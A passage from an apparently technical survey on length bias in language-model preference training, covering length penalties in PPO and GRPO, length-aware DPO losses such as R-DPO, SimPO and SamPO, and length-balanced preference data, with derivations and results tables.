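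The failures on WebGPT make sense if the reward model had learned little besides length, since canceling that signal would leave PPO with almost nothing to learn from. This explanation fits Stack less well, because about half of the reward gain there under standard PPO came from features other than length.

Dividing the reward by $\sigma$ changes the optimal policy in the same way as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ was above 1, reward scaling amounted to a stronger KL penalty, which would explain why it shortened answers and why the two methods gave such similar lengths on WebGPT and Stack.

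### ODIN's sweeps and the drifting coefficient

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger search over settings in their work on *ODIN*, the reward model with separate quality and length heads. They wanted to see how much tuning could achieve with an ordinary reward model, and compared settings by their score-length curves.

The researchers varied $\beta$ between 0.0025 and 0.02. Larger values prevented excessive growth in length but kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered its score. When they also clipped rewards, $\beta$ had little effect near the starting length.

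PPO has a separate clipping range, $\epsilon$, which limits how much one round of updates can raise the probability of a successful answer. A narrower range improved scores at a given length by about 2.5 points. With reward clipping, however, ranges of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2. Training on answers from a slightly older version of the policy led to longer answers, although it should have made the reward model harder to exploit. A well-chosen limit on the reward improved scores near the starting length, but a limit of 1 hindered learning with ReMax, the simpler training algorithm. Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing all these settings together.

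They also tested linear penalties with $\alpha$ between 0.000001 and 0.001. The penalties improved the score-length curves for both PPO and ReMax, though by less than ODIN's quality head did. A constant coefficient has a basic weakness, because the amount needed to remove the correlation between reward and length changes during training. Setting the covariance of the penalized reward with length to zero gives

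$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,\mathrm{len}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{len}) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha^* = \rho\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(\mathrm{len})}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length. All three quantities depend on the answers that the policy currently writes. Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 throughout. Early in training, the lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens and $\rho$ is 0.7, so $\alpha^* = 0.014$. Later the lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and $\rho$ is 0.3, so $\alpha^* = 0.003$. A developer who kept the first value would by then be penalizing long answers by 0.011 per token more than the correlation justifies.

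The deviation-scaled penalty adjusts to $\mathrm{sd}(r)$ but not to the other two quantities. Chen and colleagues criticized it for ignoring the covariance, but they used a fixed $\alpha$, which has to be tuned by trial and error.

### Growth that comes from the optimizer

A policy can also learn to write longer answers because of how the training algorithm averages its updates, even if the reward has no length bias. This became an issue with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers often train them with a reward that checks only whether the final answer is correct.

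Many of them use GRPO, which samples $G$ answers to a prompt and gives each an advantage $A_i$, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Leaving out clipping, the original update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{\mathrm{len}(y_i)} \sum_{t=1}^{\mathrm{len}(y_i)} \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Each token in an answer gets the same weight, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this favors shorter correct answers and longer incorrect ones.

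Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Take a group with one correct answer of 100 tokens and one wrong answer of 400, with rewards of 1 and 0. If Dr. GRPO's constant is 1,000, the weights per token are:

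| Method | Correct answer, 100 tokens | Wrong answer, 400 tokens | Wrong answer if it had 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.005 | −0.00125 | −0.005 |
| DAPO | +0.002 | −0.002 | −0.005 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.00025 | −0.00025 | −0.00025 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because the learning rate can compensate for the overall size of the weights. Under GRPO, making the wrong answer four times as long cuts the penalty on each of its tokens to a quarter. Dr. GRPO removes this reduction. DAPO gives the tokens of both answers equal weight, but a longer answer still increases the total token count, which lowers every weight in the group. DAPO's experiments used groups of 16, in which one answer affects the total much less.

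DAPO changed the averaging because very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition that GRPO hardly penalized. *HISPO* (2026) notes that the change gives all answers of above-average length more total influence on the update, including correct ones.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using competition math problems. Answers grew longer as the reward rose with both methods, but with GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers substantially shorter on test problems. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise found that GRPO's averaging left a small Qwen model with longer incorrect answers than correct ones. Hard problems also lead to long incorrect answers, so that pattern alone doesn't prove that the averaging was responsible.

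*Cliff* (2026) disputes that GRPO has such a bias. It adds up the pressure on length across a group and concludes that GRPO encourages longer answers only when the correct answers are longer on average than the wrong ones. But this criterion compares only average lengths. Suppose a group has a correct answer of 200 tokens and wrong answers of 100 and 300. The averages are equal, so the criterion predicts no growth. But because GRPO divides by length, the 100-token wrong answer gets three times as much negative weight per token as the 300-token one, and the policy shifts toward longer wrong answers.

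Removing the bias doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the averaging methods on number puzzles and math problems with two sizes of model, and the mean scores were 0.680 for GRPO, 0.672 for DAPO and 0.662 for Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's updates are also noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't include it. One was TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used in 2023. This division may therefore have contributed to the growth in answer length that Singhal and colleagues observed, but probably not much, because answers did not get longer when they trained against their harmlessness reward model.

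### Length as a cost

When a program checks the answer, extra reasoning doesn't distort the score, but it takes time and computing power. A length penalty then discourages even useful tokens unless they help enough to justify those resources. When a reward model is biased toward longer answers, the penalty is meant to correct the error in the score, so ideally it wouldn't lower the reward for useful detail.

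Reasoning can grow wastefully even when the reward is accurate. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter model, reports that answers kept getting longer on easy questions that the model already got right on its first attempt. If every answer in a GRPO group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the question has no effect on training. The growth on easy questions therefore probably came from training on harder ones. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but brought little extra reward.

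DAPO's developers used a penalty that applies only near the limit. It is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then falls in a straight line to −1 at 20,480:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \frac{16{,}384 - \mathrm{len}(y)}{4{,}096} \quad \text{for } 16{,}384 < \mathrm{len}(y) \le 20{,}480$$

They also tried leaving cut-off answers out of the update, because an answer can hit the limit even when its reasoning is sound. As they added techniques one at a time, leaving out these answers raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, from 30% to 36%, and the penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. But neither technique helped in *VL Norm*'s tests on number puzzles. Leaving out overlong answers led to the longest answers of all, probably because the policy no longer lost anything by exceeding the limit.

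A fixed limit treats easy and hard problems alike. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, instead make the penalty depend on $p$, the share of $K$ sampled answers to a problem that are correct:

$$R(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta\,\mathrm{len}(y)\,\max(p, 1/K)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the length penalty, not the KL penalty. Tokens cost most on problems that the policy always solves. The table shows results for DeepScaleR, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters:

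| Test | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81% → 80% | 2,326 → 646 |
| OlympiadBench | 47% → 51% | 3,309 → 2,107 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22% → 24% | 3,906 → 2,254 |

The savings on MATH-500 are impressive, but the gains on the harder tests may not reflect better reasoning. Xiang and colleagues cut off all answers at 4,096 tokens, and the original model averaged 3,906 tokens per answer on AIME, so it must often have reached the limit before finishing.

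The penalty is tiny. With a $\beta$ of $10^{-7}$, 2,000 extra tokens reduce the reward by at most 0.0002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty can still have a large effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers to a problem are correct, and half have 1,000 tokens and half 3,000, the advantages are +1 and −1, determined entirely by length. If just one answer is wrong, the same difference in length changes the advantage by less than 0.001. Much of the adaptation to difficulty may therefore come from GRPO rather than from $p$. The same arithmetic implies strong pressure toward short answers when every answer is wrong, although those are the problems where long reasoning is most needed.

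*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also weakens its length penalty on hard problems, but only for correct answers. Incorrect answers always get the full penalty, which should counteract the advantage that GRPO gives to long ones.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, object to subtracting a penalty at all, because a policy can then raise its reward by writing very little, whether or not the answer is any good. In their experiments, subtracted penalties of every strength they tried lowered task performance. They multiply the reward by a factor instead:

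$$R'(y) = \frac{R(y)}{1 + \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)/\overline{\mathrm{len}}}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{len}}$ is the average length of the answers in the group. With their $\alpha$ of 0.33, doubling an average answer's length lowers a reward of 0.8 from 0.60 to 0.48, but a reward of 0.1 only from 0.075 to 0.060. A policy therefore gains little by shortening bad answers. The rewards can't be negative, or dividing them would favor longer answers, so Li and colleagues first convert a reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1.

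They tested the method on math, with a checkable reward, and on chat, with a reward model. Each cell gives the score, with the average number of tokens in parentheses:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with the length factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
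| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |

In chat, GRPO doubled the length of answers but scored no better than the shorter alternative. The version of GRPO that Li and colleagues describe doesn't divide by each answer's length, so the reward model more likely caused the growth. Accuracy figures show directly that the penalty did not cut too much in math, but the only evidence for chat is another judge's verdict.

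## Length terms in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward, so a developer can't subtract a length penalty from it. A developer who wants shorter answers can relabel the preference pairs with a calibrated reward model, put a desired length in the instructions, or change the loss. Researchers who change the loss disagree about whether the length bias comes from the annotators or from the way DPO adds up token log probabilities.

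### The implicit reward

DPO starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Both answers in a pair have the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes

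$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The two terms of the margin $m$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made an answer 148 times as likely as before, its implicit reward is $0.1 \times \ln 148 \approx 0.5$.

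A language model writes one token at a time, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{\mathrm{len}(y)} s_t, \qquad s_t = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

### Whether the sum itself favors length

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this sum biases training even if the labels are fair. Suppose $s_t$ averages 0.02 in two answers of 100 and 180 tokens. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.20 and 0.36, although the policy has changed equally per token. DPO would then overestimate the lead of a longer chosen answer and underestimate the lead of a shorter one. The longer answer also contributes more terms to the update, which is

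$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\right)$$

A larger margin lowers the weight $\sigma(-m)$, so the two effects partly offset each other.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. Each derivative is inversely proportional to the probability, and long answers have tiny probabilities, so they argue that DPO concentrates on the longer answer. But training changes the model's parameters, and the chain rule introduces a factor of the same probability, which cancels the inverse one and leaves the update above. Length matters in that update because a longer answer has more terms.

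It also isn't obvious that the sum should lengthen answers. When the rejected answer is longer, the extra terms push down the probability of the long answer. Lu and colleagues tested the effect on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 60,000 preference pairs. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version of TÜLU 2 on 27,000 pairs with a longer chosen answer and, separately, on 27,000 with a shorter one. The starting model averaged 49.7% on five benchmarks. DPO gave 51.0% on the first set and 40.6% on the second, where the instruction-following score fell from 37.2% to 6.0%. SamPO, their corrected loss, gave 50.8% and 49.7% on the same sets. The form of the loss clearly matters when the chosen answer is always shorter. But the experiment shows that DPO learns badly from short chosen answers, not that the sum makes a policy verbose.

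### Answers longer than the data

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much DPO lengthens answers on two datasets. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH), chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO training, Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ led to longer answers.

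A slight preference in the data is enough to cause this, because a small $\beta$ magnifies it. DPO also compares only recorded answers and never samples from the policy during training, so nothing corrects the policy when it extends the trend to lengths that are rare in the data.

Park and colleagues checked this explanation by computing the implicit reward on the recorded answers and on the trained policies' own answers. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the recorded answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policies' answers. They conclude that DPO exploits its implicit reward outside the training data, much as PPO exploits a reward model. However, some of this correlation follows from how the implicit reward is defined. When a policy scores its own samples, the expected value of $s_t$ is the KL divergence at that token, which is never negative,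 so longer samples tend to accumulate higher implicit rewards even if the policy has no preference for length. The doubled length of the answers is better evidence for their conclusion.

### A length penalty inside the loss

Park and colleagues derive their correction, length-regularized DPO or R-DPO, by subtracting a linear penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward and repeating the steps that lead to DPO. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y))/\beta}$, and solving for the reward leaves an extra term:

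$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y) + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The annotators' choices still depend on the unpenalized reward $r$, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\Big(m + \alpha\big[\mathrm{len}(y^+) - \mathrm{len}(y^-)\big]\Big)$$

The plus sign makes the term a penalty because length already explains part of the choice, so the policy has less to learn from it. The weight on the update changes from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m - \alpha\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's length minus the rejected one's.

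With $\alpha = 0.01$, a difference of 80 tokens and a margin of zero, the weight is $\sigma(-0.8) \approx 0.31$ if the chosen answer is longer and $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$ if it is shorter. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5. The length term works like the bias expert of Shen and colleagues, except that the developer sets its strength in advance.

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH and TL;DR with several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the chosen answers in the data. Adding the length term slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. The gains were larger at matched length. Regularized policies with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.5, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on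 HH and close to 15% on TL;DR. This shows that a length penalty shortens answers with less loss of quality than a stronger KL penalty.

On HH, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of the starting model's answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate peaked there, while length continued to grow. The policy trained with the length term improved throughout two epochs and ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and answers almost half as long. GPT-4's preference for long answers can't explain the higher win rate, since it would have favored ordinary DPO.

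### What preferences can't say about the coefficient

With enough data, R-DPO fits the sum $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{len}$ to the annotators' full preference, so the policy's log-ratio term fits what remains after subtracting the length term. Suppose annotators value 80 extra tokens at 0.5 on the reward scale because they add useful detail. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the length term contributes 0.8, which leaves −0.3 for the log-ratio term. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy's odds of writing the longer answer rather than the shorter one are then $e^3 \approx 20$ times lower than the reference policy's.

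Researchers have chosen very different coefficients. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 in their tests of R-DPO, while *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) used 0.003 after a search. For an 80-token difference and no margin, a coefficient of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.02 to pairs in which the longer answer won and 0.98 to pairs in which the shorter answer won, so the policy learns almost nothing from the first group. With 0.003, the weights are 0.44 and 0.56.

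In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) replace the fixed coefficient with a learned one. They mark an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and add a parameter for each annotator's preference for long answers. They also prove that choices alone can't determine the average of these parameters, because raising every annotator's parameter while lowering the policy's own preference for long answers by the same amount leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. As with the method of Ng and colleagues, someone has to decide whether a preference that all annotators share is a bias or a real value, because the data can't separate the two.

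By default, BA-DPO keeps the policy near the reference policy's rate of long answers. On MultiPref, which has 30,847 human judgments by 227 annotators, the method removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused at both 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, with no loss in judged quality.

### Three ways to change the sum

The other designs change how the loss scores each answer. Let $\ell$ be the length of the shorter answer in the pair:

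| Method | Score of an answer |
|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta \sum_t s_t$ |
| SimPO | $\frac{\beta}{\mathrm{len}(y)} \sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ |
| LD-DPO | As in DPO, but with $\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ replaced by $\sum_{t \le \ell} \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \sum_{t > \ell} \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ |
| SamPO | $\beta \sum_{t \in S} s_t$, where $S$ is a random set of $\ell$ token positions |

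SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference policy and scores an answer by its average log-probability. Its loss is $-\ln\sigma(\text{score}^+ - \text{score}^- - \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. The average log-probability is closer than DPO's implicit reward to what guides the model when it generates text. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen answer still had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

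LD-DPO, Liu and colleagues' method, gives full weight to every token up to the length of the shorter answer and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 to the rest. If the answers have 100 and 180 tokens and $w$ is 0.5, the last 80 tokens of the longer answer count as much as 40 tokens at full weight. SamPO would instead pick 100 of the 180 tokens at random. On average, its score is the mean of $s_t$ times $\ell$, the length of the shorter answer, so SamPO resembles averaging $s_t$ with a $\beta$ that grows with $\ell$.

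These methods make different assumptions about where length bias comes from. R-DPO assumes that each extra token is overvalued by a fixed amount. SimPO and SamPO attribute the bias to summing scores over tokens. Neither removes an annotator's preference for long answers, because the chosen answer must still get a higher average or sampled score than the rejected one. LD-DPO assumes that the tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer carry most of the preference for verbosity, but those tokens may contain the substance of the answer. In the bicycle pedal example, the warning about the reversed thread comes after the 25th token, so LD-DPO would discount it.

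Liu and colleagues found that a weight of zero was never best, which suggests that the extra tokens contained useful information about quality. The best weights were 0.3 for Llama 2 13B, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B, all in their chat versions.

Averaging also has an odd effect on the policy. In DPO's optimal solution, two answers with the same implicit reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, whatever their lengths. If the implicit reward is $\beta$ times the average of $s_t$, then

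$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = e^{\mathrm{len}(y)\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses this form with a $\beta$ of 5. If a 100-token answer and a 300-token answer both have a reward of 0.1, the probability of the first rises by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7$ and that of the second by $e^6 \approx 400$. If both rewards are −0.1, the probabilities fall by the same factors. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap between the rewards, but the first case favors the longer answer and the second favors the shorter. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy has no length preference.

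None of these scores singles out the token that ends an answer, although that token determines the length. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) reversed the preference in pairs whose answers were both factually correct and differed only in style. This also made the model less likely to end the originally preferred answers, and it repeated itself endlessly until they left the end token out of the sum.

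### Comparisons on the same model

Four papers tested some of these losses on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. The table gives each method's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate minus DPO's, with the change in answer length relative to DPO in parentheses. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) compared many variants of DPO, and the table uses its results after one epoch.

| Experiment | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
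|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | +0.8 (−2%) | +4.4 (−3%) | – | – |
| Lu and colleagues | +4.2 (−11%) | +8.1 (−11%) | +8.8 (−11%) | – |
| Liu and colleagues | +0.9 (−19%) | −1.1 (−5%) | +0.6 (−6%) | +3.8 (−22%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | – | +10.0 (−13%) | – | – |

Every method here shortened answers, but the papers disagree on which works best. The first three papers each found their own method best. SimPO's advantage over DPO ranges from −1 to +10 points. Differences in training data can't fully explain this, because Lu and Liu both used UltraFeedback's existing answers. Tuning probably matters a lot. Liu and colleagues tried ten weights for LD-DPO but list only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO.

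In a human evaluation of SamPO, 30 annotators checked a 72-billion-parameter model's answers on reading comprehension, logic and role-play. They found 78.2% of the answers acceptable after SamPO, compared with 72.0% after DPO and 70.0% before either was applied. Lu and colleagues don't report how long these answers were, so it is unclear how much of the improvement had to do with length.

### When normalization gives longer or worse answers

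The pattern in the table doesn't hold for other starting models. On AlpacaEval, SimPO's answers were 26% longer than DPO's for a base version of Mistral 7B, 21% longer for the instruction-tuned version and 13% longer for the base version of Llama 3. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO barely exploits length because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. But for the instruction-tuned Mistral, the length-controlled rate was lower, at 32.1% compared with 34.8%.

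The SimPO ablation is stronger evidence that averaging helps. On the base Mistral, removing averaging lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, and answers grew by 26%, with long, repetitive passages. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, the rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1%, although answers became 6% shorter. So averaging can improve answers without shortening them. The ablation doesn't show that DPO needs averaging, because SimPO, unlike DPO, has no reference policy to constrain the model.

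Lu and colleagues found the opposite problem on HH and TL;DR. GPT-4 compared each policy, trained from Pythia 2.8B, with a version fine-tuned only on the chosen answers:

| Method | HH: win rate (tokens) | TL;DR: win rate (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5% (250) | 61.0% (54) |
| R-DPO | 69.0% (246) | 58.1% (47) |
| SimPO | 78.9% (15) | 33.3% (32) |
| SamPO | 82.8% (113) | 65.7% (70) |

SimPO's answers on HH averaged 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred answer offered to give the user some links, while SimPO replied only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers 78.9% of the time, so the high win rate did not reflect how seriously SimPO had overcorrected for length. On TL;DR, its summaries were often too short to be useful, and some were ungrammatical. SamPO's answers were half as long as DPO's on HH, but its summaries were 29% longer than DPO's on TL;DR.

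With TÜLU 2 13B, SimPO's answers were 10% shorter than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was 7.8%, lower than the starting model's 10.0%. Its accuracy on grade-school math was 29.6%, compared with 43.4% for DPO.

### Length-normalized DPO on newer models

SimPO changes several things at once, so it is a poor test of length normalization alone. Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner test by adding only length normalization to DPO, keeping the reference policy and retuning $\beta$. After three epochs on Llama 3 8B, answers were 10% shorter. The length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, while the raw win rate stayed at about 42%. When Meng and colleagues labeled their pairs with a stronger reward model, SimPO and DPO also tied in raw win rate, at 47.5%, and SimPO's answers were 11% shorter.

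Developers have adopted the normalized loss for newer models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used it to train six open models, including versions of Apertus, OLMo 2 and SmolLM 3. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes the loss as producing more concise answers and more stable training. *SteadyThought* (2026) presents SimPO as an effective remedy for length bias, although SimPO's record across models is mixed.

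*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that length normalization can also hurt. Adding it to the paper's version of DPO, which gives some tokens more weight than others, significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. If normalization also shortened the answers, a judge's preference for longer answers could account for some of the drop.

The paper notes that normalization effectively lowers $\beta$, which makes comparisons harder to interpret. Applying a $\beta$ of 5 to the average log-ratio gives each token a weight of 0.1 in a 50-token answer but only 0.01 in a 500-token answer. Normalization therefore weakens the restraint on long answers more than on short ones. Retuning $\beta$ can correct the average strength of the restraint, but a single value can't restore the original strength at every length.

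## Balancing and matching preference data by length

If longer answers win too often in the preference pairs, a developer can change the data instead of the loss, by dropping some pairs or adding new ones in which length can't explain the choice. The developer can then use the data to train either a reward model or a policy.

### Three ways to construct the pairs

Length balancing uses only existing pairs. Singhal and colleagues group the pairs by difference in length, in bins 10 tokens wide. If the longer answer won more often than the shorter one in a bin, they drop pairs in which it won until the two counts match. With 20 pairs, this could look as follows:

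| Difference in length | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 tokens | 5 | 4 | 4 and 4 |
| 20–29 tokens | 6 | 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 30–39 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

Always picking the longer answer is right for 12 of the original 20 pairs, but only for 8 of the remaining 16.

Length-matched pairs contain answers of similar length but different content, and content-matched pairs contain answers of similar content but different length. The three answers to the bicycle pedal question can form one of each:

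| Type of pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Complete, 75 tokens | Short, 25 tokens |
| Length-matched | Complete, 75 tokens | Padded, 75 tokens |
| Content-matched | Short, 25 tokens | Padded, 75 tokens |

A reward model that fits all three pairs must rank the complete answer first and the padded one last. No length penalty could produce that ranking if the complete and padded answers had equal scores before the penalty. A developer who considers padding harmless could label the content-matched pair a tie. Either choice of label requires someone to identify which words are padding.

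Balancing requires only token counts, so it can't make that distinction. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the longer answer in a pair leads by $d$. If a developer keeps a fraction $k$ of the pairs in which the longer answer won and all the pairs in which it lost, the odds that it wins in the remaining data are $k e^d$. A reward model that fits these data perfectly therefore learns a lead of

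$$d + \ln k$$

In the middle bin of the example, $k$ is 0.5, so the longer answer's lead shrinks by 0.69. If its 25 extra tokens contain a warning that annotators value at 0.5, the longer answer ends up 0.19 behind. Balancing therefore acts as a length penalty whose size depends on the imbalance in the data, and the penalty applies to useful detail as much as to padding.

### Balanced data in practice

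Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on balanced data and on two other altered versions of each dataset. Each cell gives the accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the within-prompt correlation of reward with length:

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
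| Truncated by confidence | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| With random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

They then used these reward models in PPO. Here each cell gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO:

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Original | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
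| Balanced by length | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Truncated by confidence | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| With random pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's preference for long answers and almost everything else it had learned. The model's accuracy was 52.6%, lower than the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer. Lost data probably doesn't explain the low accuracy, because balancing removed only about 11% of the pairs if the imbalance was similar at every difference in length. Singhal and colleagues give no PPO result for this reward model, probably because the reward didn't rise in training, as in their other failed runs.

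Balancing worked best on Stack. The balanced reward model was slightly more accurate than always picking the longer answer, which is right 59.6% of the time, and it no longer favored length. The policy trained with this reward model wrote shorter answers than even the starting model, yet won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. Judges biased toward length would have lowered that figure, so the improvement is probably real.

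On RLCD, where the longer answer won 63.1% of the time, balancing barely changed the correlation, possibly because the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in more than length. They came from a model prompted to be helpful, so they also differ in specificity or tone, and longer answers may be more likely to have these qualities. By the formula above, balancing lowers the longer answer's lead by about 0.54 on this dataset, which wouldn't matter much if specificity and tone produce large gaps in score.

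Developers of newer models also control length in their preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes doing this for DPO. The model's answers became much shorter and its benchmark scores fell. After further reinforcement learning, however, it did better than the version without length control, so a developer who looked only at the scores after DPO would have dropped a useful change.

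### Which pairs carry the length signal

Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs teaches the reward model to rely on length. To identify them, they trained each reward model for five passes through the data and computed its mean confidence on every training pair, leaving out the noisy first pass:

$$\bar{c}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{e=2}^{5}\Big[r_e(x_i, y_i^+) - r_e(x_i, y_i^-)\Big]$$

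Here $r_e$ is the reward model after pass $e$. Easy pairs have a large positive value, and a large negative value means the model confidently favored the rejected answer.

The share of pairs in which the longer answer was preferred rose steadily across groups of increasing mean confidence, most clearly on WebGPT.

But some of this pattern would appear regardless of why the model favors length. If scores rise with length, the gap $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$ is automatically larger when the longer answer was preferred than when the shorter one was. To find out whether the easy pairs caused the model's preference for length, researchers have to remove them and retrain.

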